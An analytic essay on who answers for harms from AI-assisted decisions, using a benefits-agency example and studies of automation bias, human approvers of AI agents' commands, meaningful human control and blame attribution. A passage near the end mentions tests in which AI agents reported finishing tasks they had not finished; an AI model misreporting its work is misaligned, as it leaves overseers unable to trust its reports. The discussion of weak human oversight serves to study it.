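Answering to the people harmed gets harder as more people are involved. Three officers can easily answer to one family. But if a dozen other people worked on the model and each of a thousand families may question all fifteen, they will have to give fifteen thousand answers. The agency could reduce the burden by holding a public inquiry where each person explains their part once.

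Choosing whom to ask first need not be arbitrary either, because Kiener allows that some people have a stronger obligation to answer. The manager who gave the officers four minutes for each file can probably tell the families more than A can about why nobody found the mistake. But the agency risks injustice if it sends A to answer for everyone just because her name is on the file.

### Liability, vicarious responsibility and declarations

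Strict answerability only requires a person to account for what she did, and she can avoid blame by showing that she took care. It differs from strict liability, under which a court can punish her or make her pay compensation for an act regardless of her state of mind, even if she proves that she took care. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, develops this account of answerability using a different legal idea, the reverse burden of proof, which requires the defendant to prove something in her own defence.

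Strict answerability also differs from vicarious responsibility, which is responsibility for what another agent or a process has done. Parents, for example, may have to apologise and pay when their child breaks a neighbour's window. The philosopher Trystan Goetze uses this idea to argue that computing professionals should take responsibility for harm caused by the systems they build. Vicarious responsibility comes from a person's connection with whatever did the harm, whereas strict answerability, as Kiener defines it, requires the person to have contributed to the harm. A manager who took over the benefits department a week after the payment stopped isn't strictly answerable for the loss, because she did nothing to cause it, but she might be vicariously responsible for what her department did.

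In his 2022 work on taking responsibility for harm caused by AI, Kiener compared declaring oneself answerable to making a promise. A promise gives the other person control over an obligation, since she can insist on it or release the promiser from it. Kiener argued that people who have been harmed similarly want someone to *owe* them an explanation, and want to decide whether to demand it, because this gives them a say in what happens next. He held that only people involved in developing or using the system have the power to make themselves answerable in this way, since an apology from a stranger might be insulting.

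The main objection was that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener can give a better reply by appealing to strict answerability. The person who makes the declaration was already answerable, along with many others. By making it, she permits people to hold *her* answerable, so singling her out is no longer unjust. In his book, Kiener compares this to a state waiving its immunity. The comparison is a good one because the waiver lets a court hear a claim that already existed.

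The agency's director could make such a declaration, and it would help the families if she knew how the mistakes had happened and was willing to tell them. But Thompson's complaint about leaders who "take responsibility" also applies. If the families stop asking questions once the director has volunteered, her declaration protects everyone else who should have answered.

Kiener also thought that employers could make accepting answerability a condition of certain jobs, because it is a much lighter burden than accepting punishment. This seems reasonable for approvers if the agency puts them in a position to answer.

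### Buddeberg on shared responsibility

According to *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026), an approver can answer for a decision only if she has enough time, can understand the recommendation, is familiar enough with how the system works, and gives proper thought to the decision's moral and legal aspects. If nobody can understand why the system reached its conclusion, she can't justify that conclusion to anyone. At best, she can explain why people chose to use the system.

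An officer with four minutes and a model's score could still give the short answer Kiener accepts from the lorry driver, but she couldn't tell the family why the model picked them. Buddeberg expects more than Kiener, because she thinks people owe understandable reasons to those affected by their actions.

Buddeberg also argues that responsibility goes beyond answering for one's own actions. The philosopher Karl-Otto Apel held that everyone who can take part in public discussion shares responsibility for identifying social problems and making sure someone is assigned to solve them. Iris Marion Young reached a similar view by thinking about sweatshops. Consumers, manufacturers and governments all help to sustain bad working conditions, but each can avoid liability by pleading ignorance, pressure from competitors or lack of power. Young argued that they still share a responsibility to work together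 to change those conditions. Buddeberg applies this to the AI industry, where people in East Africa and South-East Asia often prepare training data for very low pay.

The sweatshop excuses are much like the officers'. An officer may not have known about the error, may have been following her employer's procedure, and may have been unable to save the payment by refusing. Even if this excuses what she did, she can still collect examples of wrong recommendations and join her colleagues in asking for more time. Someone with more power, such as the director, should do more.

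Young also included the victims, so the families would share responsibility for reforming the agency without being to blame. They have a strong motive to change the procedure, and they know things about its effects that officials may not. Buddeberg acknowledges that people in their position often depend on help from others with more resources.

Shared responsibility of this kind avoids Kiener's dilemma, since many people can work on a reform at once and nobody has to choose a few of them to question. But a duty that everybody shares is easy to neglect. Apel partly addresses this by including a duty to make sure that particular people receive particular tasks. A family still won't learn from shared responsibility alone who stopped its payment and why, and Buddeberg doesn't intend shared responsibility to replace individual responsibility.

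### Whether an answer is enough

An explanation may seem a weak response to serious harm. A family that lost its home because of a wrongly stopped payment may feel that an officer who explains herself politely and returns to work has got off lightly.

Kiener replies that people can still blame her if her answer shows she was at fault. He adds that once we have a fair and workable practice of making people answer, it is unclear why we would need blame as well.

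The first part of this reply is convincing. If A took every reasonable care, it would be wrong to blame her no matter how much the family lost. But Kiener's further claim goes too far. Suppose B's honest answer is that she had known for months that the model was making mistakes and couldn't be bothered to report them. The family has good reason to resent B, and it would be unfair to A to treat their answers alike. Kiener accepts that blame may be appropriate in such a case, so blame must do something that an answer alone does not.

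Answers also mean little if nobody can check them. A could tell each of a thousand families "I did my best", and so could a colleague who never opened a file. When the lorry driver says it, the police can examine his brakes and work out how fast he was going. The families would need similar evidence about A, such as a record of what was on her screen and how long she spent on each file.

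## When a signature counts as a decision

Suppose the agency does keep such a record, and it lists 300 files that officer A approved in an eight-hour day. She had an average of 96 seconds for each file if she took no breaks.

If a proper check takes ten minutes, A could have checked 48 files that day, leaving 252 unchecked. If 3% of the model's recommendations are wrong, the 300 files contained about nine mistakes, and 48 files chosen at random would include one or two of them. So even a conscientious reviewer could not have found most of the mistakes in that time.

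A's signature still helped cause the families' losses, and she may owe them an answer. But she deserves blame for a wrong decision only if she was in a position to get it right.

### What an approver needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

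- *Causal power.* Some action open to her would make a relevant difference to the risk.
- *Epistemic access.* She knows enough to recognise the risk and the action that would reduce it.
- *Self-control.* She can decide on that action and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions.* She wants to reduce the risk.

They hold that the first three conditions make an officer morally responsible, so an officer who meets them but doesn't care whether the files are right is responsible but ineffective. An officer who cares a great deal but has 96 seconds for each file may be neither responsible nor effective.

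For a signature to count as a decision, the approver needs information, time, competence and the authority to refuse. The information must be independent of the system's explanation of its recommendation. If A's screen shows only a score and the model's explanation of it, she can check whether the two are consistent, but not whether the income belongs to this family. To check that, she has to read the letter in the file or call the family. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check independently. Giving them the system's reasons doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes them trust wrong advice more.

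Time is useful only if the approver can stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. She has plenty of time, but she lacks self-control in their sense.

Competence can also fade while a person relies on a system. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who looked for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. They found growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI, but in only 22.4 per cent of those they later did without it. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other explanations, such as a change in the patients. But if the doctors did lose skill, an agency can't assume that an officer who started as a good reviewer has remained one.

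An approver has authority to refuse only if her refusal can have an effect. Sterz and colleagues call a disconnected stop button a "pseudo-option", and distinguish it from a real option that is merely unattractive. Under the two-of-three rule, A's refusal is a real option, because it saves the payment whenever B and C disagree. It would be a pseudo-option if a supervisor reversed every refusal.

Paperwork can weaken this authority too. If A must write a report to refuse a recommendation but only has to click to approve it, she may approve a file she doubts because she can't put her doubts into words. Sterz and colleagues warn about this, though they think having to explain themselves generally makes people more careful. The agency could remove the imbalance by asking for a sentence of explanation for either decision.

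People seem to notice when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to its crash than those who had a meaningful choice.

### How well people check

Even approvers with time and training often accept wrong advice. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 per cent to 46 per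 cent among very experienced ones.

Experience helped, but more than half of the experts' ratings were still wrong when the advice was wrong. We can't infer from these percentages how often radiologists miss things at work, because the experimenters had invented the advice, and a real product that was wrong so often might not stay in use.

One proposed remedy is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's answer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this on 48 physicians, who classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They told the physicians that the system had been right 96 per cent of the time in validation, but its accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally zero. Half of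 the physicians saw the AI's answer first. The others had to give their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. At first they did worse than the AI would have done alone. Later they did better than the AI, but worse than the physicians who judged first had done before seeing its advice. Those physicians' unaided answers didn't get significantly worse during the experiment, so the physicians were replacing correct answers with wrong ones.

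In the last block, the physicians who judged first were right only 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, and because the AI was always wrong, reversing its answers would have scored 100 per cent. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. Eighteen did so when asked directly about changes.

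More than a third of the "physicians" in this experiment were final-year medical students. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information. In the last block, the researchers also paired each recording with a picture of a different recording, so it is unclear how much of the final result was due to the bad advice. With 24 people in each group, the experiment is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it is a reason not to rely on judging first as a safeguard.

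Other evidence favours judging first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it first. The two results are compatible, because a person can form an independent view and then lose confidence in it. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that this happened in their experiment, where physicians' confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they believed the 96 per cent figure and concluded that the mistakes were theirs.

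A physician who defers for this reason isn't careless, because she listened to the recording and had been told that the machine was nearly always right. If a hospital keeps repeating an accuracy figure that is no longer true, it is more to blame for her mistake than she is. The hospital can also notice the change more easily than she can, because it can compare thousands of results. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the person who reviews single outputs from those who monitor the system over weeks. They warn that an institution creates only an illusion of control if it makes people responsible for preventing harm without enabling them to prevent it.

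Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that, apart from causing errors, this kind of deference interferes with people's autonomy and with their duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high. This implies that an officer who approves everything unread does something wrong even on a day when the model makes no mistakes. The families whose payments rightly stopped that day still didn't get the human judgement that the agency had promised them.

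### A dangerous command among routine ones

The largest recent test of human approvers comes from Anthropic, which wanted to replace them. Its AI agent Claude Code, which writes and runs software, can ask the user for permission before each action. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests.

An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would have the same rate if three in a hundred requests were dangerous. To find out whether people are checking, we need to know what they do with the dangerous requests.

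Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. At A's pace of 96 seconds per file, she would reach her fiftieth file after 80 minutes.

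Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company published these results to explain why it was making the checker the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and had no code of their own to lose. A developer might be more careful with her own project, but it is less clear that a benefits officer would be, since she loses nothing herself if a family's payment stops.

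When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. This suggests that they pay more attention when deciding what to do than when deciding whether to allow the next small step. It doesn't mean that they find dangers in the plans, since many of the rejected plans were probably just not what the user wanted.

### Adding a second reviewer

An institution might respond to a low catch rate by adding another reviewer. Suppose each reviewer catches 13.6 per cent of mistakes, and either can block a decision. A mistake then gets through only if both miss it. If they err independently, the probability of this is 0.864 × 0.864, or about 75 per cent. The institution would need five such reviewers to catch half of the mistakes, and about fifteen to match Anthropic's automatic checker.

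The two-of-three rule does even worse, because one officer who spots the mistake can't save the payment alone. The table below gives the percentage of mistakes that would get through under each arrangement.

| Approvals needed to stop a payment | Officers err independently | Officers all miss the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One officer's | 86% | 86% |
| Both of two officers' | 75% | 86% |
| All of three officers' | 64% | 86% |
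| Any two of three officers' | 95% | 86% |

A majority vote among independent reviewers improves on a single reviewer only if each catches more than half of the mistakes. So if the officers are as inattentive as the testers and err independently, one officer would protect families better than the agency's panel of three.

Real officers are unlikely to err independently, because they all start from the same output. Sterz and colleagues describe how a judge who sees that a computer has rated a defendant high-risk will tend to notice facts that fit the rating. B and C would see the same score as A, so they would tend to overlook the same facts. They would also have the same quota, and if the letter about the family's income is missing from the screen, none of them would see it. In the extreme case, the second reviewer catches only errors the first has already caught, so the agency pays a second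 salary without catching any more errors.

The agency could make its reviewers more independent by giving them different information. For example, B might see the family's documents without the score, while C telephones the family. It could also record each officer's opinion before showing her the score and pass any disagreement to someone else, so that she can't abandon a correct answer. Still, two people who each catch 13.6 per cent of mistakes can together catch at most 27.2 per cent, even if they never catch the same one, so the agency would also need to give them time to read.

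### Tracking and tracing

Debates about autonomous weapons produced a more general standard than approval, called meaningful human control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough to meet this standard, because someone may be there only to press a button when a light goes on. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

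A system meets the *tracking* condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To test this, we ask what it would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow. It was tracking the snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

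Suppose, similarly, that the benefits model flags families who live at shared addresses, because many overpaid families in its training data did. It would flag such a family whether or not the family was entitled to its payment, so the model doesn't track entitlement. But the condition applies to the whole arrangement, including the people in it. If A reads the files and rejects the wrong recommendations, the agency's decisions can still track entitlement. If she approves every recommendation, they don't, because a flagged family's payment would stop whatever was in its file.

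Tracking doesn't guarantee that a decision is good. A commander might use a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers because she wants to attack both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon tracks her reasons, even though they are bad, and that she is plainly culpable.

Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what the system can do and how its use may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for how they use it. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap.

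The benefits agency would be in the same position if its data analyst knew that the model often misjudges families at shared addresses but left questions of hardship to the officers, who had heard only that the model is 97 per cent accurate. The agency could fix this by telling the officers what the analyst knows.

However, the tracing condition requires only one suitable person. If the agency's director has read the test results and accepts responsibility for using the model, the condition is met even if none of the officers understands anything about it. So meaningful human control doesn't require A's signature to be a real decision, and three signatures on every file don't guarantee it.

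### The approver who never looked

Suppose A approved a family's file without opening it and didn't know that the recommendation was wrong. She is excused only if she isn't to blame for her ignorance. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, contrasts two views of when ignorance is blameworthy. Volitionists, like Zimmerman, say she is to blame only if she was aware that she ought to find out more. Attributionists say she is to blame whenever her ignorance results from a lack of moral concern.

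If A thought "I ought to read this" and then didn't bother, she is to blame on both views. The views differ if she has approved unread files for so long that it no longer occurs to her to open one. A volitionist can then blame her only if she knew at some earlier time that she was falling into a bad habit. An attributionist can blame her for the lack of concern her habit reveals, if someone who cared about the families would have thought to open the file.

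But not every lapse reveals a lack of concern. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system has worked well for a long time, and that this can lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A may care about the families and still have stopped looking because nothing ever seemed to go wrong. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, thinks that the volitionist's idea of control is too narrow, and proposes one based on a person's capacities. On such a view, A's responsibility depends on whether she was able to realise that she should look and had a fair chance to do so, even if the thought never crossed her mind. This seems the best of the three approaches for approvers, because its verdict depends on their working conditions. A had a fair chance if she was given half an hour and a readable file, but not if she was given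 96 seconds and a score.

Even then, she may be to blame for something she did earlier. The usual example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to control her car when she crashes but is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this derivative responsibility, which we trace back to a time when the person did meet the conditions for responsibility.

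Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to people who work with machines. A pilot should check his aircraft's systems before he flies, or have somebody else do it. If he neglects this and the systems then prevent him from avoiding a collision, he may be responsible because of that neglect. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he did his part and they didn't do theirs, we should trace the responsibility to them. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks too difficult.

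On her first morning, A might reasonably assume that the agency had given her enough time to read each file. By the end of the week, she knows that it hasn't. If she says nothing and keeps signing, she is like a pilot who takes off after noticing that his controls are stiff. If she tells her manager and he refuses to change the quota, she has a much better excuse, though she still knows that each signature will falsely suggest that somebody has read the file.

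The manager has a weaker excuse than A. He set the quota, and he could easily have divided eight hours by 300 to see how little time A had for each case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention Bernard Williams's story of Jim, in which a captain gives Jim a choice between shooting one prisoner and letting all of them die. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds the captain responsible for the threat because he created the choice. The manager likewise created A's choice between signing without checking and falling behind.

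The manager may reply that the director gave him the target and too few staff. We should then ask, as we did of him, whether the director knew what the target meant and could have set a different one. Several people can be to blame, so finding the director at fault doesn't clear a manager who never objected.

The quota doesn't excuse everything an officer does under it. Suppose that on quiet days A has only 40 files, with 12 minutes for each, and still approves every one within 20 seconds. The quota can't explain this, and she probably wouldn't have read the files on busy days even if she had had the time. She couldn't have found most of the mistakes on busy days, so it is hard to blame her for missing them, but she can be blamed for not trying. An inquiry could distinguish her from a conscientious colleague by comparing their busy days with their quiet ones.

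### Setting the rules beforehand

AI agents make the quota problem worse because they take many small actions toward a goal. Baum and colleagues suppose that the agent managing the professor's mail handles dozens of items an hour, which is about A's pace. If the professor had to approve every item, she might as well answer the mail herself. If she saw only monthly totals, she would learn of problems too late.

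They argue that she should therefore exercise much of her control before the agent acts. She writes what they call a normative agenda, which sets out what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she looks at what the agent did and revises the agenda. She still approves some actions individually, and the agenda determines which ones.

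This approach can deal with harms that no single approval would reveal. The professor might well let the agent send an unpublished manuscript to someone who has asked for it and has a good reason to see it. But after half a dozen such approvals, a confidential paper is circulating widely. She is more likely to prevent this with a rule about confidential work than by reviewing each message separately.

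It also changes what she has to answer for. Baum and colleagues don't ask whether she foresaw or controlled the particular message that did harm, since she gave up that control when she delegated the work. They ask whether her agenda protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she inspected and revised it as carefully as the risks demanded. They distinguish three situations:

- The agenda was reasonable and she inspected the results properly, but harm occurred anyway. She must answer for it, because her answerability doesn't depend on fault, but she isn't to blame.
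- She wrote the agenda carelessly or never looked at the results. She may be to blame.
- She did her part, but the system failed to follow the agenda. The company that provided the system must answer for that failure.

More than one of these can apply to the same harm, in which case the professor and the company are each fully answerable. Her role also explains why the responsibility is hers in particular. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp worried that if everyone has a reason to prevent some harm, a system that tracks this reason doesn't track any particular person's reasons. Baum and colleagues reply that the professor's agenda includes reasons she has as her students' supervisor and as a member of her university.

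One objection is that this approach may create an illusion of control, since an institution could write an agenda, hold regular inspections and file the minutes without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues cite *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) on a similar danger, that a human in the loop merely lends legitimacy to decisions she doesn't control. They reply that their account helps people recognise when oversight is only for show. A real agenda gives reasons, not just rules, and a real inspection looks for patterns across many actions. The professor also remains answerable however much paperwork she has produced.

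They admit that none of this prevents the illusion. Their reply helps an investigator who has access to the files, but an outsider can see only that the paperwork exists. Asking whether an inspection has ever changed the agenda would be more informative. If hundreds of inspections have changed nothing, either the first draft was already very good or nobody is really inspecting it.

The other main objection concerns moral luck, the way blame seems to depend on things outside a person's control. Suppose two professors write the same sensible agenda. One receives an unusual request that the agenda doesn't cover, and her agent causes serious harm. The other never receives such a request. It would be unfair to treat the first professor's bad luck as a fault by calling her agenda inadequate.

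Baum and colleagues reply that their account changes where luck enters but doesn't remove it. A person with case-by-case control is lucky if the system happens to act well, while a person who sets an agenda is lucky if her rules happen to cover what comes up. She is answerable in either case, and she can still offer the excuse that she couldn't reasonably have anticipated the request. Baum and colleagues add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck.

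This is a good reply in principle. In practice, the missing rule will look obvious once somebody has been hurt, and the people judging the first professor may find it hard to believe that she couldn't have thought of it. They could guard against this by comparing her agenda with what other careful people were writing at the time. The two professors' agendas would then get the same verdict, even though harm occurred in only one case.

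Baum and colleagues' account covers only one person supervising one or more agents. They say that extending it to several supervisors, or to an institution acting as the supervisor, would take further work. The account also requires systems that reliably follow an agenda and leave records a person can read. They think current agents don't meet these requirements, and cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. They conclude that nobody should yet deploy a high-risk agent if effective oversight of it depends on requirements it can't meet.

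The person who sets the rules needs the same things an approver does. If her employer gives her an hour a month to inspect ten thousand actions, she has about a third of a second for each, and her inspection is worth no more than A's signature.

Still, the benefits agency could use part of the idea. Instead of asking officers to approve every recommendation, it could write rules for which ones need a person's review, such as those based on an income record with a different name or address. If the rules selected one file in ten, A would have 30 files a day instead of 300, and 16 minutes for each instead of 96 seconds. Her signature on those files could then count as a decision. No officer would read the other 270, so if one contained a mistake, the family would have to put its questions to whoever wrote the rules.

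## How people assign blame between approvers and AI

If the thousand wrongly stopped payments became a scandal, officer A might receive a great deal of blame even if she deserved very little. Journalists would find her signature long before an inquiry found that she had 96 seconds for each file.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) warns that a person may be blamed when an automated system fails, even though she had little control over it. The paper calls her a moral crumple zone because the blame she absorbs protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

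One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly showed how much was left, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". But the managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running.

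Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became extreme and started again whenever a pilot began to correct it. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. American news reports mostly blamed the pilots.

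Elish claims that blame tends to fall on the nearest human and that this is unfair, and the two claims need different kinds of support. Newspaper headlines are evidence of whom people blamed, but a few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. Elish also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and by the time the story came out, investigators had spent months on it and found the manufacturer at fault.

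Blame can also shift long after an accident. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), a French appeals court ruled in May 2026 that the two companies were "solely and entirely responsible" for the loss of Flight 447. A lower court had cleared them in 2023, and both say they will appeal. The ruling doesn't refute Elish, who expects crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, because it came seventeen years after the crash.

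The claim that people blamed the operators unfairly depends on what the operators could have done. Elish accepts that they made real mistakes and that the pilots had enough information to recover. The complaint might therefore be that people blamed the operators too much, or that they blamed the managers and manufacturers too little. Blaming one group more doesn't require blaming another less, so correcting one of these faults need not correct the other.

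### The lending experiments

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments, with 1,801 participants, on how people divide responsibility. Each participant read about a two-member team that assesses loan applications at a bank. The team was either a person and an AI system or two people. Participants then learned that an audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, but the story didn't indicate which member had made it.

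Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the human employee they were judging and the other team member. Some imagined being that employee. In the table below, 0 means the other team member is fully responsible, 100 means the employee is fully responsible, and 50 is an equal split. The last column gives Cohen's *d*, which compares the difference with the usual spread of answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

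| Experiment and mistake | Person judged | Paired with AI | Paired with a human | Difference | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 | 0.24 |
| 2. Falsified financial records | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 | 0.71 |
| 2. Wrong file numbers | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 | 0.60 |
| 3. Loans that clients couldn't repay | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 | 0.52 |
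| 4. Discrimination | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 | 0.40 |
| 4. Discrimination | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 | 0.46 |

People consistently held the human about ten points more responsible when her partner was an AI system. This only partly supports Elish's claim about where blame falls, because in the first experiment, people who imagined working with the AI still assigned it slightly more than half of the responsibility.

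Nyilasy and colleagues think the difference arises because people see an AI system as less free to decide. In the second experiment, ratings of each member's autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point difference. However, participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so they may have been justifying their earlier answers.

A more serious limitation of the slider is that participants could divide responsibility only between the approver and the AI, so anyone who mainly blamed the bank's managers or the software company could not say so. Three of the experiments also averaged the answers to three questions, including who should take most of the punishment. Punishing software is hard to imagine, so that question may have pushed the averages towards the human. The first experiment, which used only the question of who was more responsible, found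 the smallest difference. But participants answered the three questions similarly, so the punishment question probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

The researchers did not preregister the experiments, and the participants only read about a bank. None of them had approved a loan.

### The drone experiment

In *Don't blame me*, by contrast, Faas and colleagues had 274 people make decisions. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it rated unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

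The AI's advice was perfect for the first nine flights. On the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

People with only one action available felt less responsible than each of the other groups, but the groups with two, four and six actions didn't differ significantly. The effect was large, as the reported Kruskal-Wallis *H* of 98.87 implies that the number of actions accounted for roughly 36 per cent of the variation in people's ranked answers. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly between the groups. Ratings of the AI system's responsibility differed only between the groups with one and six actions, and that effect was much weaker, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation.

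Nobody in any group could have saved the tenth drone, but participants with two or more options felt more responsible for its loss, in line with the choice they seemed to have.

Another possible explanation is that people with more options had also made more mistakes on the earlier flights. They may have felt responsible for the last crash partly because they had already crashed other drones. The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone was at risk.

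The group with one option resembles officer A, who can only approve or refuse. Its members rejected the AI's choice in just 22 of about 700 decisions. But rejecting it did not help rescue the drone, whereas A's refusal can save a payment if B and C disagree. The result applies best to approvers whose refusals have no effect.

### The triage experiments

*In the loop, out of sync*, a study for a 2026 conference in Utrecht, examined how people judge an organisation's leaders, which the lending and drone experiments barely covered. Its 780 participants read about a hospital patient who died after an AI system wrongly gave them low priority. They rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

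In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse had to authorise each decision, could intervene if necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Ratings of the AI system were effectively the same in all three cases. Ratings of the nurse were very similar whether she had to authorise decisions or could only intervene, but differed greatly when she had no control (*d* above 1.39), presumably because people blamed her less. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed (*d* above 0.73).

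Baum and Laux distinguish sharply between the gate and the switch, but the participants apparently didn't. A hospital that turned its nurses from gates into switches would change their causal role but have little effect on how the public judged them.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it didn't, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but blame for the nurse did not change significantly. The effects were small, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board. So people can recognise that those in charge designed a system badly and still blame its user just as much.

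These experiments used one kind of accident, and the participants were members of the public. A hospital inquiry would have more evidence and might reach a different conclusion.

### Observers and approvers

The lending and drone results can both hold, even though AI seems to increase human responsibility in one and reduce it in the other, because they make different comparisons. The lending experiments replaced a colleague with an AI system. Every drone participant worked with an AI system, and only the number of options changed. Officer A might feel more responsible with a model than with a human partner, and still feel less responsible when she has nothing to decide.

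The choice of comparison matters in other studies too. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame* describes research in which people held an AI driving assistant partly responsible, but not a navigation instrument without AI. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), people saw someone who acted selfishly on a human's advice as less responsible than someone who followed an AI's, but they punished both equally. An AI system may therefore reduce its user's perceived responsibility more than an ordinary tool does, but less than a colleague would.

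*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether human or machine. This finding is harder to reconcile with the lending results. The results probably differ because the study's participants knew who had done wrong, while the bank's audit named only the team. People may blame the human by default when they don't know what happened. If so, a record showing that A's screen left out the crucial letter would protect her from public blame as well as from an inquiry.

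Observers and approvers also differ in how much responsibility they assign to the same role. In the fourth lending experiment, observers assigned 64 points of responsibility to Jo, an employee who worked with an AI system, while people who imagined being Jo assigned themselves 56. The gap was about as large when Jo's partner was human, so it seems to reflect people's ordinary tendency to judge themselves more leniently. Perhaps more surprisingly, those who imagined being Jo accepted more than half of the responsibility even though nothing suggested that they had made the mistake.

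The gap could be wider for real approvers. The drone participants felt less responsible when they had no real choice, but bad system design by others didn't reduce how much people blamed the nurse. An officer may sincerely believe she could have done nothing, while the public blames her because she signed off. This is only a conjecture, since a badly designed system isn't the same as a lack of options. To test it, researchers would have to ask approvers and observers about the same decision.

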